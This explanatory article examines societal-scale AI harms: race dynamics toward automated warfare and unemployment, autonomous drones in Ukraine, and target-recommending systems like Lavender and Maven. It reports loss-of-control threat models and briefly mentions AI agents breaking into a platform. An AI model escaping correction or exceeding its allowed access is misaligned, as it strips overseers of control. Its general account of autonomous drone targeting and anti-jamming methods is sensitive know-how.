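# Societal-scale harms from advanced AI: automated warfare, mass unemployment and loss of human control

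## Three feared harms and the argument that connects them

Societal-scale harms from artificial intelligence (AI) affect a large part of a society, or of humanity, and not just the users of one product. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of such risks, uses the term for damage to a society as a whole, and also for harm to individuals once enough of them suffer it. Researchers have included many other harms under this heading, such as engineered pandemics and mass disinformation. Automated warfare, mass unemployment and loss of human control over AI systems share a core fear that people will hand a job or a decision to a machine and then be unable to take it back.

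### What would count as each harm

Automated warfare is fighting in which machines make the decisions to attack. Its basic unit is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's role in an attack by its place relative to a "loop" of decisions. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only watch and stop it, and when humans are out of the loop, no one can do either. Critics of autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control", which means that a person must understand a use of force and be able to decide on it. Diplomats at the United Nations have not agreed on a definition of the term.

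Automated warfare could do harm at the scale of a society through mass killing by autonomous weapons, or through a "flash war", a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. A single drone that kills the wrong person does grave harm, but not on that scale. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, model the idea of a flash war on the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes. The market soon recovered, but the deaths in a flash war could not be reversed. Hendrycks et al. also expect autonomous weapons to make wars easier to start, because a leader who sends machines has fewer deaths to justify to voters.

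Mass unemployment would be a societal-scale harm if AI removed the demand for human work across most of the economy, so that people who lost one job could not find another and most households could no longer live on wages. This would go well beyond layoffs at one firm or the decline of one trade, which new machines have caused many times. The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1952 that machines would replace more and more workers. Earlier machines mostly made workers more productive, but Hendrycks and colleagues think AI agents (systems that take many steps towards a goal on their own, using software tools) could be different. An agent with human-level ability could, by definition, do newly created jobs as well as existing ones. People without work would then depend on whoever owned the agents.

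Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems that matter to them. Definitions differ on how severe it must be. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A stricter definition from the same report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A runaway program that engineers shut down after a few days would not qualify under the stricter definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems that actively undermine control and people who passively cede it. Some researchers call the latter gradual disempowerment. In February 2026,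 the safety report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. Five months later, AI agents belonging to the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How researchers came to group them

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) discuss all three fears in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda that grew out of a 2015 conference and an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The agenda treats them separately, with unemployment as a topic for economists, autonomous weapons as one for lawyers and ethicists, and control as one mostly for computer scientists. Some of its questions are still relevant, including whether autonomous weapons might cause "accidental" wars and how to build a system that will not try to avoid being switched off. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also warn that "unemployment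 is not the same as leisure", because people without jobs are often unhappy and isolated even when they have enough to live on.

Critch and Russell, both at Berkeley, sorted the risks in 2023 by who is accountable. The first question in their decision tree is whether any single group is responsible for the technology. If so, the next questions are whether that group expected a large effect, expected harm, intended harm, and acted for a state. The answers yield six types of harm, from "diffusion of responsibility", where nobody in particular is to blame, to weaponization by states. They complained that most earlier papers on societal-scale risk had looked only at the misalignment of a single advanced AI, one whose goals differ from what people want.

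In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety sorted AI risks by four causes: malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue" AIs that escape control. They attributed both automated warfare and mass unemployment to the race, which connected two previously separate fears in a single argument.

### The race argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. A machine can make some decision, or do some job, faster or more cheaply than a person.
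2. Whoever hands it over first gains an advantage over a rival.
3. The rival, who now faces defeat or bankruptcy, hands it over too, and the advantage disappears.
4. Both sides now work at a pace that people cannot follow, and neither can go back alone. Each has less control than it wanted.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story about military leaders who phase out human control one decision at a time. The leaders know that a malfunction could start a war. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they suspect their adversaries will automate anyway. A table with two armies can represent this situation. The numbers rank the four possible outcomes for each army, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with army A's rank first.

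| | Army B keeps people deciding | Army B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Army A keeps people deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Army A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If army B keeps humans making the decisions, army A gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 4 by automating. If B automates, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by automating. Automating is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both automate and get 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

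The remedy depends on how each army ranks the outcomes. The story supports the claim that both armies prefer joint restraint to joint automation, and that each dreads being the only one to hold back. It does not establish that an army would rather automate alone than see both sides refrain, which is the ranking in the table. If each army instead liked joint restraint best, distrust would be the only obstacle, and inspections that let each side see what the other was doing might remove it. Under the table's ranking, each army would cheat even if it were certain of the other's good faith, so an agreement would need a penalty as well as inspections.

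The choice to automate also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who think that more autonomy brings a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman weapons, while refraining brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They argue that a rational leader may then accept the 10 percent risk. Let D be the harm of defeat and C the harm of losing control. The expected harm is 0.10 × C from automating (ignoring any remaining chance of defeat) and 0.99 × D from refraining, so automating looks better only if C is less than 9.9 times D. A leader who sees defeat as the end of the nation might believe that it is. Anyone who thinks human extinction is more than ten times as bad as a lost war should refrain, even on these invented and rather extreme odds.

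The argument also requires step 1 to be true, because a machine that is no better than the person it replaces offers no advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point to an AI that beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in virtual dogfights in 2020. This is decent evidence of how well AI performs in simulators, but weaker evidence of how well it would perform in real combat.

The same argument applies to work. Two firms in the same market choose whether to keep their staff or replace them with AI, just as the armies chose whether to keep people deciding or automate. A firm that replaces its staff can charge less. Its competitor then loses customers until it does the same or closes, much as a clothing company with hand looms could not have kept up with companies with industrial ones.

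The argument fits this case less closely. Two armies in a flash war both suffer, but two firms that have both replaced their staff may be content, at least while people can still afford their products. Workers lose the most, but they have no move in the table. So the firms may rank the outcomes differently from the armies, and the harm looks more like pollution, which falls on outsiders. Armies could therefore want a treaty for their own sake, whereas firms would mostly need pressure from a government or a union. Competition also passes some of the savings on to customers, which is a gain to weigh against the loss.

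Critch and Russell extend the same race to loss of control in a story called "The Production Web". Companies adopt software that manages staff, then software that replaces them. Companies that insist on human workers cannot match their competitors' prices. Products get cheaper, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Eventually the automated companies trade mainly with one another, in a closed loop that needs no human input, and their own boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they do not, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The story is fiction and assumes that software and robots can do almost any job. But people in it lose control without any machine having to rebel, because each company hands over a little more when its competitors do.

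### Malfunction, deliberate use and competition

The race is one of several ways AI can do harm, and what might help depends on which one is involved. In a malfunction, a system does something its builders and users did not intend, as when an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. In deliberate use, a person directs a working system to do harm, as when an army sends the same weapon against a village. In harm by competition, every system may work and still produce a result that nobody may want. For example, two armies' automated defences could turn a border incident into a war even if each responded exactly as designed.

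These causes reinforce one another. Competition also produces malfunctions, because developers in a hurry have a reason to skip careful testing. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in only 25 months to meet foreign competition. Its fuel tank could explode in a rear collision.

AI safety work is the research, testing and rules that aim to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage when they do not. It deals mainly with malfunction. For example, the technical part of the agenda by Russell and colleagues has four branches. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validity checks that the specification was the right one. Security keeps unauthorized people from manipulating the system, and control lets people correct it once it is running. All four take the wishes of the system's rightful operator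 as given.

An obedient AI can therefore still cause automated warfare and mass unemployment. A weapon that passes those checks kills the people its operator orders it to kill. An AI bookkeeper that passes them does the bookkeeper's job, and the more reliable it is, the more reason an employer has to dismiss the bookkeeper. Safety work can reduce some of the harm from war, since fewer false alarms mean fewer accidental battles, and developers can withhold dangerous capabilities from some users. Critch and Russell note that methods for keeping AI out of criminals' hands might also keep it from states that lack strong AI laboratories. A state with its own strong laboratory doesn't depend on outside developers for access.

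Of the three harms, safety work addresses loss of control most directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it under malfunctions and puts effects on the labour market under "systemic risks". The malfunction category fits an AI system that resists correction much better than it fits the Production Web, where people give up control through a long series of sensible purchases.

### The 2026 expert survey

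*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to estimate how likely these harms are. It surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds. The experts were given a list of 24 risks and rated only those they claimed to know about. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030.

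An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or less tangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if current practices continued, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 15 to 27.5 percent. Their estimate fell to 12 percent if governments and organizations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. For inequality and unemployment, the estimate was 11 percent even with those efforts. For AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, the efforts lowered the estimate by 8 points to 9 percent.

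Weapons and unemployment stayed above 10 percent and misaligned AI did not, roughly as expected if technical safeguards mainly prevent malfunctions. But the gap is only two or three points, which is too small to rely on, and the experts' written reasons are better evidence. From these, Saeri and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining risk comes from market structure and the distribution of gains, which safeguards inside a model cannot fix. Peter Slattery, a co-author, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is a risk "that creates other risks". The survey's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists competition policy and labour protections among the possible remedies.

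The percentages depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and a catastrophe need not involve any deaths. A wave of computer crime that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, because MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* records that experts were to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. Yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of AI "causing mass harm that could kill millions". Unemployment would also reach $100 billion in losses if two million people each lost a year's wages of $50,000, even though the economy would still need nearly all its workers. The weapons category is also broad, covering autonomous weapons, malware, germs and nuclear arms.

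Only 84 of the experts on the panel claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and 66 of inequality and unemployment. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than practised forecasters do. They deliberately left "pragmatic" efforts vague, so each expert may have had different policies in mind. The panel answered between September and November 2025, before the July 2026 break-in and anything else that AI systems did that year.

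## Drones that choose their own targets in the war in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to depend on small, cheap attack drones. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot finds a target and flies the drone into it, and the drone explodes. Engineers on both sides have shifted more of this work to onboard software. In two reported cases, one Ukrainian and one Russian, the software also chose what to hit, and people died.

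### From remote control to autonomy

A drone attack has five steps, and engineers can automate each one separately. A drone can fly itself to a town and still need a pilot to choose what it attacks. It becomes an autonomous weapon when it also chooses the target.

| Step | Under remote control | On board the drone |
|---|---|---|
| **Navigation** | The pilot steers by video, or the drone follows satellite signals | Software compares the camera's view with stored images of the terrain |
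| **Detection** | The pilot spots objects on a screen | Software labels objects, such as "truck" or "person" |
| **Selection** | The pilot decides which object to attack | Software picks an object of a kind it has orders to attack |
| **Final approach** | The pilot steers | Software tracks the object and steers towards it |
| **Strike** | The pilot hits the target or drops a bomb | The drone does so without a command |

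Radio jamming is a major reason for the change. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video. It works best close to whatever it protects, where its own signal is strong and the distant pilot's is weak. The pilot therefore tends to lose contact with the drone on the final approach, when steering matters most.

With "last-mile targeting", the pilot clicks on an object while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying at it after the link fails. Early versions followed a patch of pixels and could lose a vehicle that drove into a shadow, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Newer software recognizes the vehicle itself, and The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that does this for roughly $70. Jamming cannot stop Ukrainian drones from flying the last few hundred metres this way, according to BBC's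 *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. CSIS found that the range at which software could recognize a target had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. This lets pilots hand over control earlier in the flight.

Jammers can also block satellite navigation signals, or fake them to lead a drone astray. Drones can get around this by navigating with a camera, as American Tomahawk missiles did in the 1980s. The equipment has since become far smaller. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by the technology site AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, describes the roughly 20-kilogram control unit of a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile. Camera navigation now runs on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card.

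Detecting targets takes more computing power, but a commercial module that costs a few hundred dollars is enough. The software can then propose targets for a person to approve, or attack them without approval. AIN and Molfar argue that no technical obstacle prevents a move from the first to the second. Jamming is also a reason to let drones select targets, because a pilot who has lost the video feed cannot do so. If the link fails before a target is found, a drone that cannot select its own can only fly to preset coordinates, while one that can is still able to search for moving vehicles.

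Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's signals. But the cable limits how far the drone can fly, and each of these drones still needs a pilot.

Armies want at least the automatic guidance because it reportedly makes drones much more likely to hit. CSIS put the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Raising the rate from 10 to 80 percent cuts the average number of drones needed for one hit from ten to 1.25. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's rate rose from 20 to 80 percent with the company's product. His figures are preliminary and he has a stake in the product, and CSIS relied on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who had no controlled comparison. Even half the reported gain would still save many drones.

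A person normally picked the target in these attacks, so the figures measure only how well the software flies the drone. They support the first step of the race argument (that a machine does some job better than a person) for steering but not for choosing targets.

Until recently, experts thought it would be some time before drones in Ukraine chose their own targets. One told GZERO Media that autonomy there was "very partial" (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). AI sometimes served as a backup. In one attack on Russian aircraft, it took over when drones lost their signal, according to Business Insider (*Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*). Azhnyuk said that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass deployment would be harder.

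### The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar

The first widely discussed claim of an autonomous attack on people, which is still disputed, came from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating soldiers of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel wrote that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any drone had selected and killed someone on its own, and the manufacturer, STM, said that an operator had to approve each attack.

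The claim that Ukraine has used drones that choose their own targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In June 2026 he told the magazine New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, on the eastern front. The magazine published his account on 10 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). One of the institute's professors had commented on the article.

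SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) describes how ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". In this mode they searched for targets and attacked them with no video or other connection to their operators. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Pilots later flew other drones over the area to inspect the results and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

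Nobody watched the attack, so the claim that the drones killed these soldiers is an inference from what the pilots saw afterwards. Artillery and piloted drones also kill people at the front, and a picture of a body does not always show which weapon was responsible. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers and concluded, some months after the supposed test, that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". But its interviewees might not have known about a single test, or might have kept quiet.

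The claim is still technically plausible, because the drones were set to destroy anything in the area and so did not have to solve the hardest problem, telling one kind of person from another.

The test does not show that the drones were effective. Ten drones for three known targets is a rate of 30 percent, well below what CSIS reported for drones with a human-chosen target. The rate may be low because there was little else in the area to hit, or because several drones struck the same truck. The test therefore does not prove the military value of keeping people in the loop, although one academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that it must have. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Ars Technica, adds that nobody knows how the drones compared with human pilots. It also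 quotes a Ukrainian commander whose pilots use only semi-autonomous drones and make the key decisions themselves.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48 (Gizmodo, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*). Russian air strikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, but this one was unusual because Ukrainian investigators and officers believe that no person picked the drone's final target (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

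By their account, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. There, its software searched for the kinds of objects it could recognize and most likely chose the propane tanks. The drone never reached them because it failed to get around a nearby building, according to The Insider.

The drone flew in a group of about six that had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report. This rules out ordinary remote control but does not prove autonomy, since a drone flying to preset coordinates would also transmit no signals.

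The computer on board is better evidence. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American chip company Nvidia, which Russia had not encrypted. Ukrainian officials say it held images of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which kinds of objects the drone would attack. Kramer and his colleagues photographed such computers in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outsiders can be fairly sure that Russia was flying drones with these computers in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine says Russia had been testing them since May. Ukraine's account is consistent, but outsiders have to take its word for what the code did.

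The drone's degree of autonomy is also debatable. People chose the gas station and the kind of object to hit, and software chose the individual tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects. It still counts as an autonomous weapon if the investigators are right, but it had much less freedom than the Ukrainian quadcopters, which could attack anything in their area.

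The crash was a malfunction, but a person had decided to attack a gas station. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have flown a bomb into propane tanks in a city, and more people might have died. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at gas stations and military recruitment centres.

Nvidia also could not easily have prevented the attack. It does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but the computer is a consumer product for students and hobbyists, and resellers offer it widely. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) presents this as a sign of how hard it is to keep such technology from an adversary.

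### The attacks on Kyiv in late 2026

By the end of the year Russia was using autonomous guidance in larger and faster drones. On 2 December it struck Kyiv with drones that had such guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She cites an estimate by the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against the city in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin believes that Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a test range, adjusting its guidance software and checking the results in videos that residents post online. Other analysts give more traditional reasons for the raids, such as Russia's failure to advance at the front and a greater willingness to take risks.

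Jamming drones that choose their own targets may now endanger the people it is meant to protect. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report in which Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that the standard program makes a jammed drone keep searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while a different program makes it strike anywhere. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre in a residential district of Kyiv and killed at least four people, though Skuratov gives no evidence that this drone chose its own target.

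### How a good detector can flag mostly civilians

International humanitarian law requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. A detector's error rate alone does not show how well a drone would do this, because the result also depends on the mix of civilians and combatants in the area.

Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 percent of combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. The table shows what happens in two places with ten combatants each. The numbers are averages, so 0.1 civilians means one civilian in every ten such places.

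| | Civilians present | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Front line** | 2 | 9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| **Town** | 200 | 9 | 10 | 53% |

The detector is equally accurate in both places, but nearly everyone it flags at the front line is a combatant, while more than half of the people it flags in the town are civilians. Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.05 percent to bring the share of civilians among the people flagged in the town down to the front-line level.

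Real detectors may do much worse than this one. Kateryna Bondar, a drone specialist at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved", partly because much of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analog cameras. A detector that flags every person would flag all 210 people in the town, 95 percent of them civilians.

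This simplified example assumes that the detector works equally well everywhere and looks at each person once. A drone that circles a city until it finds something gives its software many more chances to make a mistake. So a successful test near Chasiv Yar, where most civilians had fled, is very weak evidence of how the same drone would behave over Kyiv.

### The case for autonomy, and the replies

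Ukraine's main argument for autonomy is its shortage of soldiers. Russia is usually estimated to have about three soldiers for every Ukrainian one, and drone pilots have become prime targets. A drone that needs no pilot exposes fewer people and works under jamming that would defeat a piloted one. In an interview for The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom the government removed as defence minister in 2026, said he expects robots eventually to do all the fighting, in a "kill zone" without people. He also hoped to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, so for now autonomy would mostly spare the soldiers of the side that has it.

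Supporters also expect machines to make fewer mistakes. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could be fatal, whereas a drone is expendable. Tired pilots also make errors. Some experts told Kramer that weapons should one day be required to have AI, because an ordinary artillery shell cannot detect what it will hit. Even GPS-guided missiles have often struck the wrong places under human control, as a feature in the AI Incident Database points out. This is a good argument for preferring an autonomous drone to a shell, but a weaker one for preferring it to a piloted drone, because the pilot can also see the target.

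A drone's pilot can accept a surrender, and under the laws of war a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. If a soldier like him raises his hands, a pilot may notice and turn the drone away. An autonomous drone would need software that recognizes raised hands, a white cloth or a wounded man who has stopped fighting. As Kokhanovskyy describes it, Terminator mode makes no allowance for soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

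A target's surroundings can also change after launch. During a demonstration in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a self-guiding drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually found its target, a car on a training field. In a city, a bus full of people could stop next to the target in that time. An operator with a working video link could call off the attack, but without a link the drone would have to detect the change itself.

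It may be hard to find out why an attack went wrong. As Mako explains in Small Wars Journal, a drone without a data link may leave no video and no operator's log. Investigators would then struggle to determine whether the attack was lawful, or whether the commander, the manufacturer, the programmers or the state should answer for it. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the maps and code on a computer only because Russia had not encrypted it. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to keep Russia from copying it. A rule could require drones to record their camera footage, but the drone's explosion would often destroy the recording.

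The low price of the drones makes all these problems worse. AIN and Molfar argue that even a 25 percent error rate does not matter to an attacker with enough drones. To hit 75 correct targets, the attacker launches 100 drones instead of 75, and the other 25 hit something else, harming whoever lives there. An army that does not care about those people has little reason to wait for better software.

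More careful armies may then feel they have to follow. Fedorov, who was himself part of this race, once said that Ukraine must field AI drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that such incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

### What Ukraine's rules permit

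According to journalists and researchers, Ukraine's rules let software navigate, recognize targets and fly the final approach, but require a person to decide on the attack. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on "fully autonomous targeting at the final stage". Mako describes a broader ban, on any AI in the final stage of interception. That can hardly be right, because Ukrainian troops openly use AI for last-mile targeting, which happens at this stage. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on the autonomous targeting of humans, which might not cover vehicles and buildings. The exact limit is hard to pin down, partly because Ukraine had no legal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system", according to CSIS.

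The 2024 test would have broken these rules as they now stand, unless they contain an exception for experiments. Fedorov has since said that Ukraine is testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks as of August 2026.

The rules may soon change. Officials who appeared with Kokhanovskyy in June said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step. Ukraine also takes part in talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which have yet to produce binding rules. In October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported a warning from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

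## Software that proposes targets for a person to approve

Before launching a weapon, armies also use AI to decide what to attack. Software combines surveillance data and proposes people or places as targets. Unlike the drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine, this software relies on an officer to approve or reject each proposal. But an officer with a long list and little time may approve a target without really judging it.

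### From surveillance data to a ranked list

Defense One (2026) lists six steps that traditionally lead to an American strike. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders.

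The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, brings much of this work into one program. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition models search drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each potential target. When an officer clicks on a box, the program ranks the available aircraft and missiles by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen.

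Membership of an armed group is rarely visible from the air, so software that proposes people as targets needs other clues. Lavender, an Israeli program, reportedly learned what known militants had in common and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of those characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets. The training data also included some civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024), so the program may have learned to treat some of their habits as signs of a militant.

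Somebody has to choose a cut-off for any such score. Lowering it adds people to the list who resemble militants less than those already on it. The length of the list therefore depends on a policy decision that an officer who reviews one name at a time may never see.

### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army had used the program of that name to list Gazans as suspects for assassination, and that the list reached 37,000 people at one point. The sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts Fortune could not verify. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and, in the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

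The army did not deny that Lavender existed (Nover, *Israel's lethal AI*). But it told The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army says that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to on this last point, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

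Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. This is only a rough estimate of the time actually spent, because the 20 seconds come from one officer's account of their own practice and some of the marked people may never have come up for approval. The table shows how much staff time longer checks would have taken, assuming that each officer reviews names for ten hours a day.

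| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Officers needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **20 seconds** | 206 hours | 1 |
| **5 minutes** | 3,083 hours | 11 |
| **1 hour** | 37,000 hours | 124 |

Checking each name for an hour would have taken 124 officers a month. Few soldiers can assess raw intelligence, and a suspect's location may be useful only briefly, but 124 is a small number of officers for a large army at war, so the length of the list does not fully explain the short checks. Fortune reports another reason from the officers, who considered most people on the list too unimportant to deserve more time.

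The officers also put Lavender's accuracy at 90 percent. If that figure refers to people on the list, a 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. It appears to, because Abraham writes that the army approved the use of the lists after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names. Not everyone on the list was killed, and the error rate depends on whom the staff counted as a militant. Since 3,700 people are only one in 600 of Gaza's population of about 2.2 million, the program could seem extremely accurate when measured against the whole population and still be wrong about a tenth of the people it marked.

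Checking the target's sex would have caught few of these errors, because it can remove a woman from a list of supposed male militants but not a man the program has wrongly marked. An officer would have to look at the evidence behind the score to catch that mistake, and according to Abraham's sources nobody required that.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could check it, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students do a simulated flight task, watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Some students had only the gauges, while others also had a computer aid that alerted them to those readings and recommended what to do. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and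 that the gauges were always right.

The aid gave no alert for some events that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of these events, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. The aid also recommended the wrong action for some events, and students followed these recommendations about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted the aid.

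Students in a laboratory may be less careful than officers who know that a mistake can kill. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students who were held accountable for their accuracy made fewer such errors. But the students had the correct answer in front of them, and an officer reviewing a target often does not. The missed events are especially relevant to targeting, because an officer who expects software to flag schools may stop looking for them.

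### Maven in the Iran war

The United States relied heavily on Maven in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said that the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Hvylya, citing The Washington Post, adds that Maven supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by strategic importance.

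The role of language models is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to find points of interest but did not directly create targets. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) still called it unclear exactly how, and how much, American forces were using such tools in Iran.

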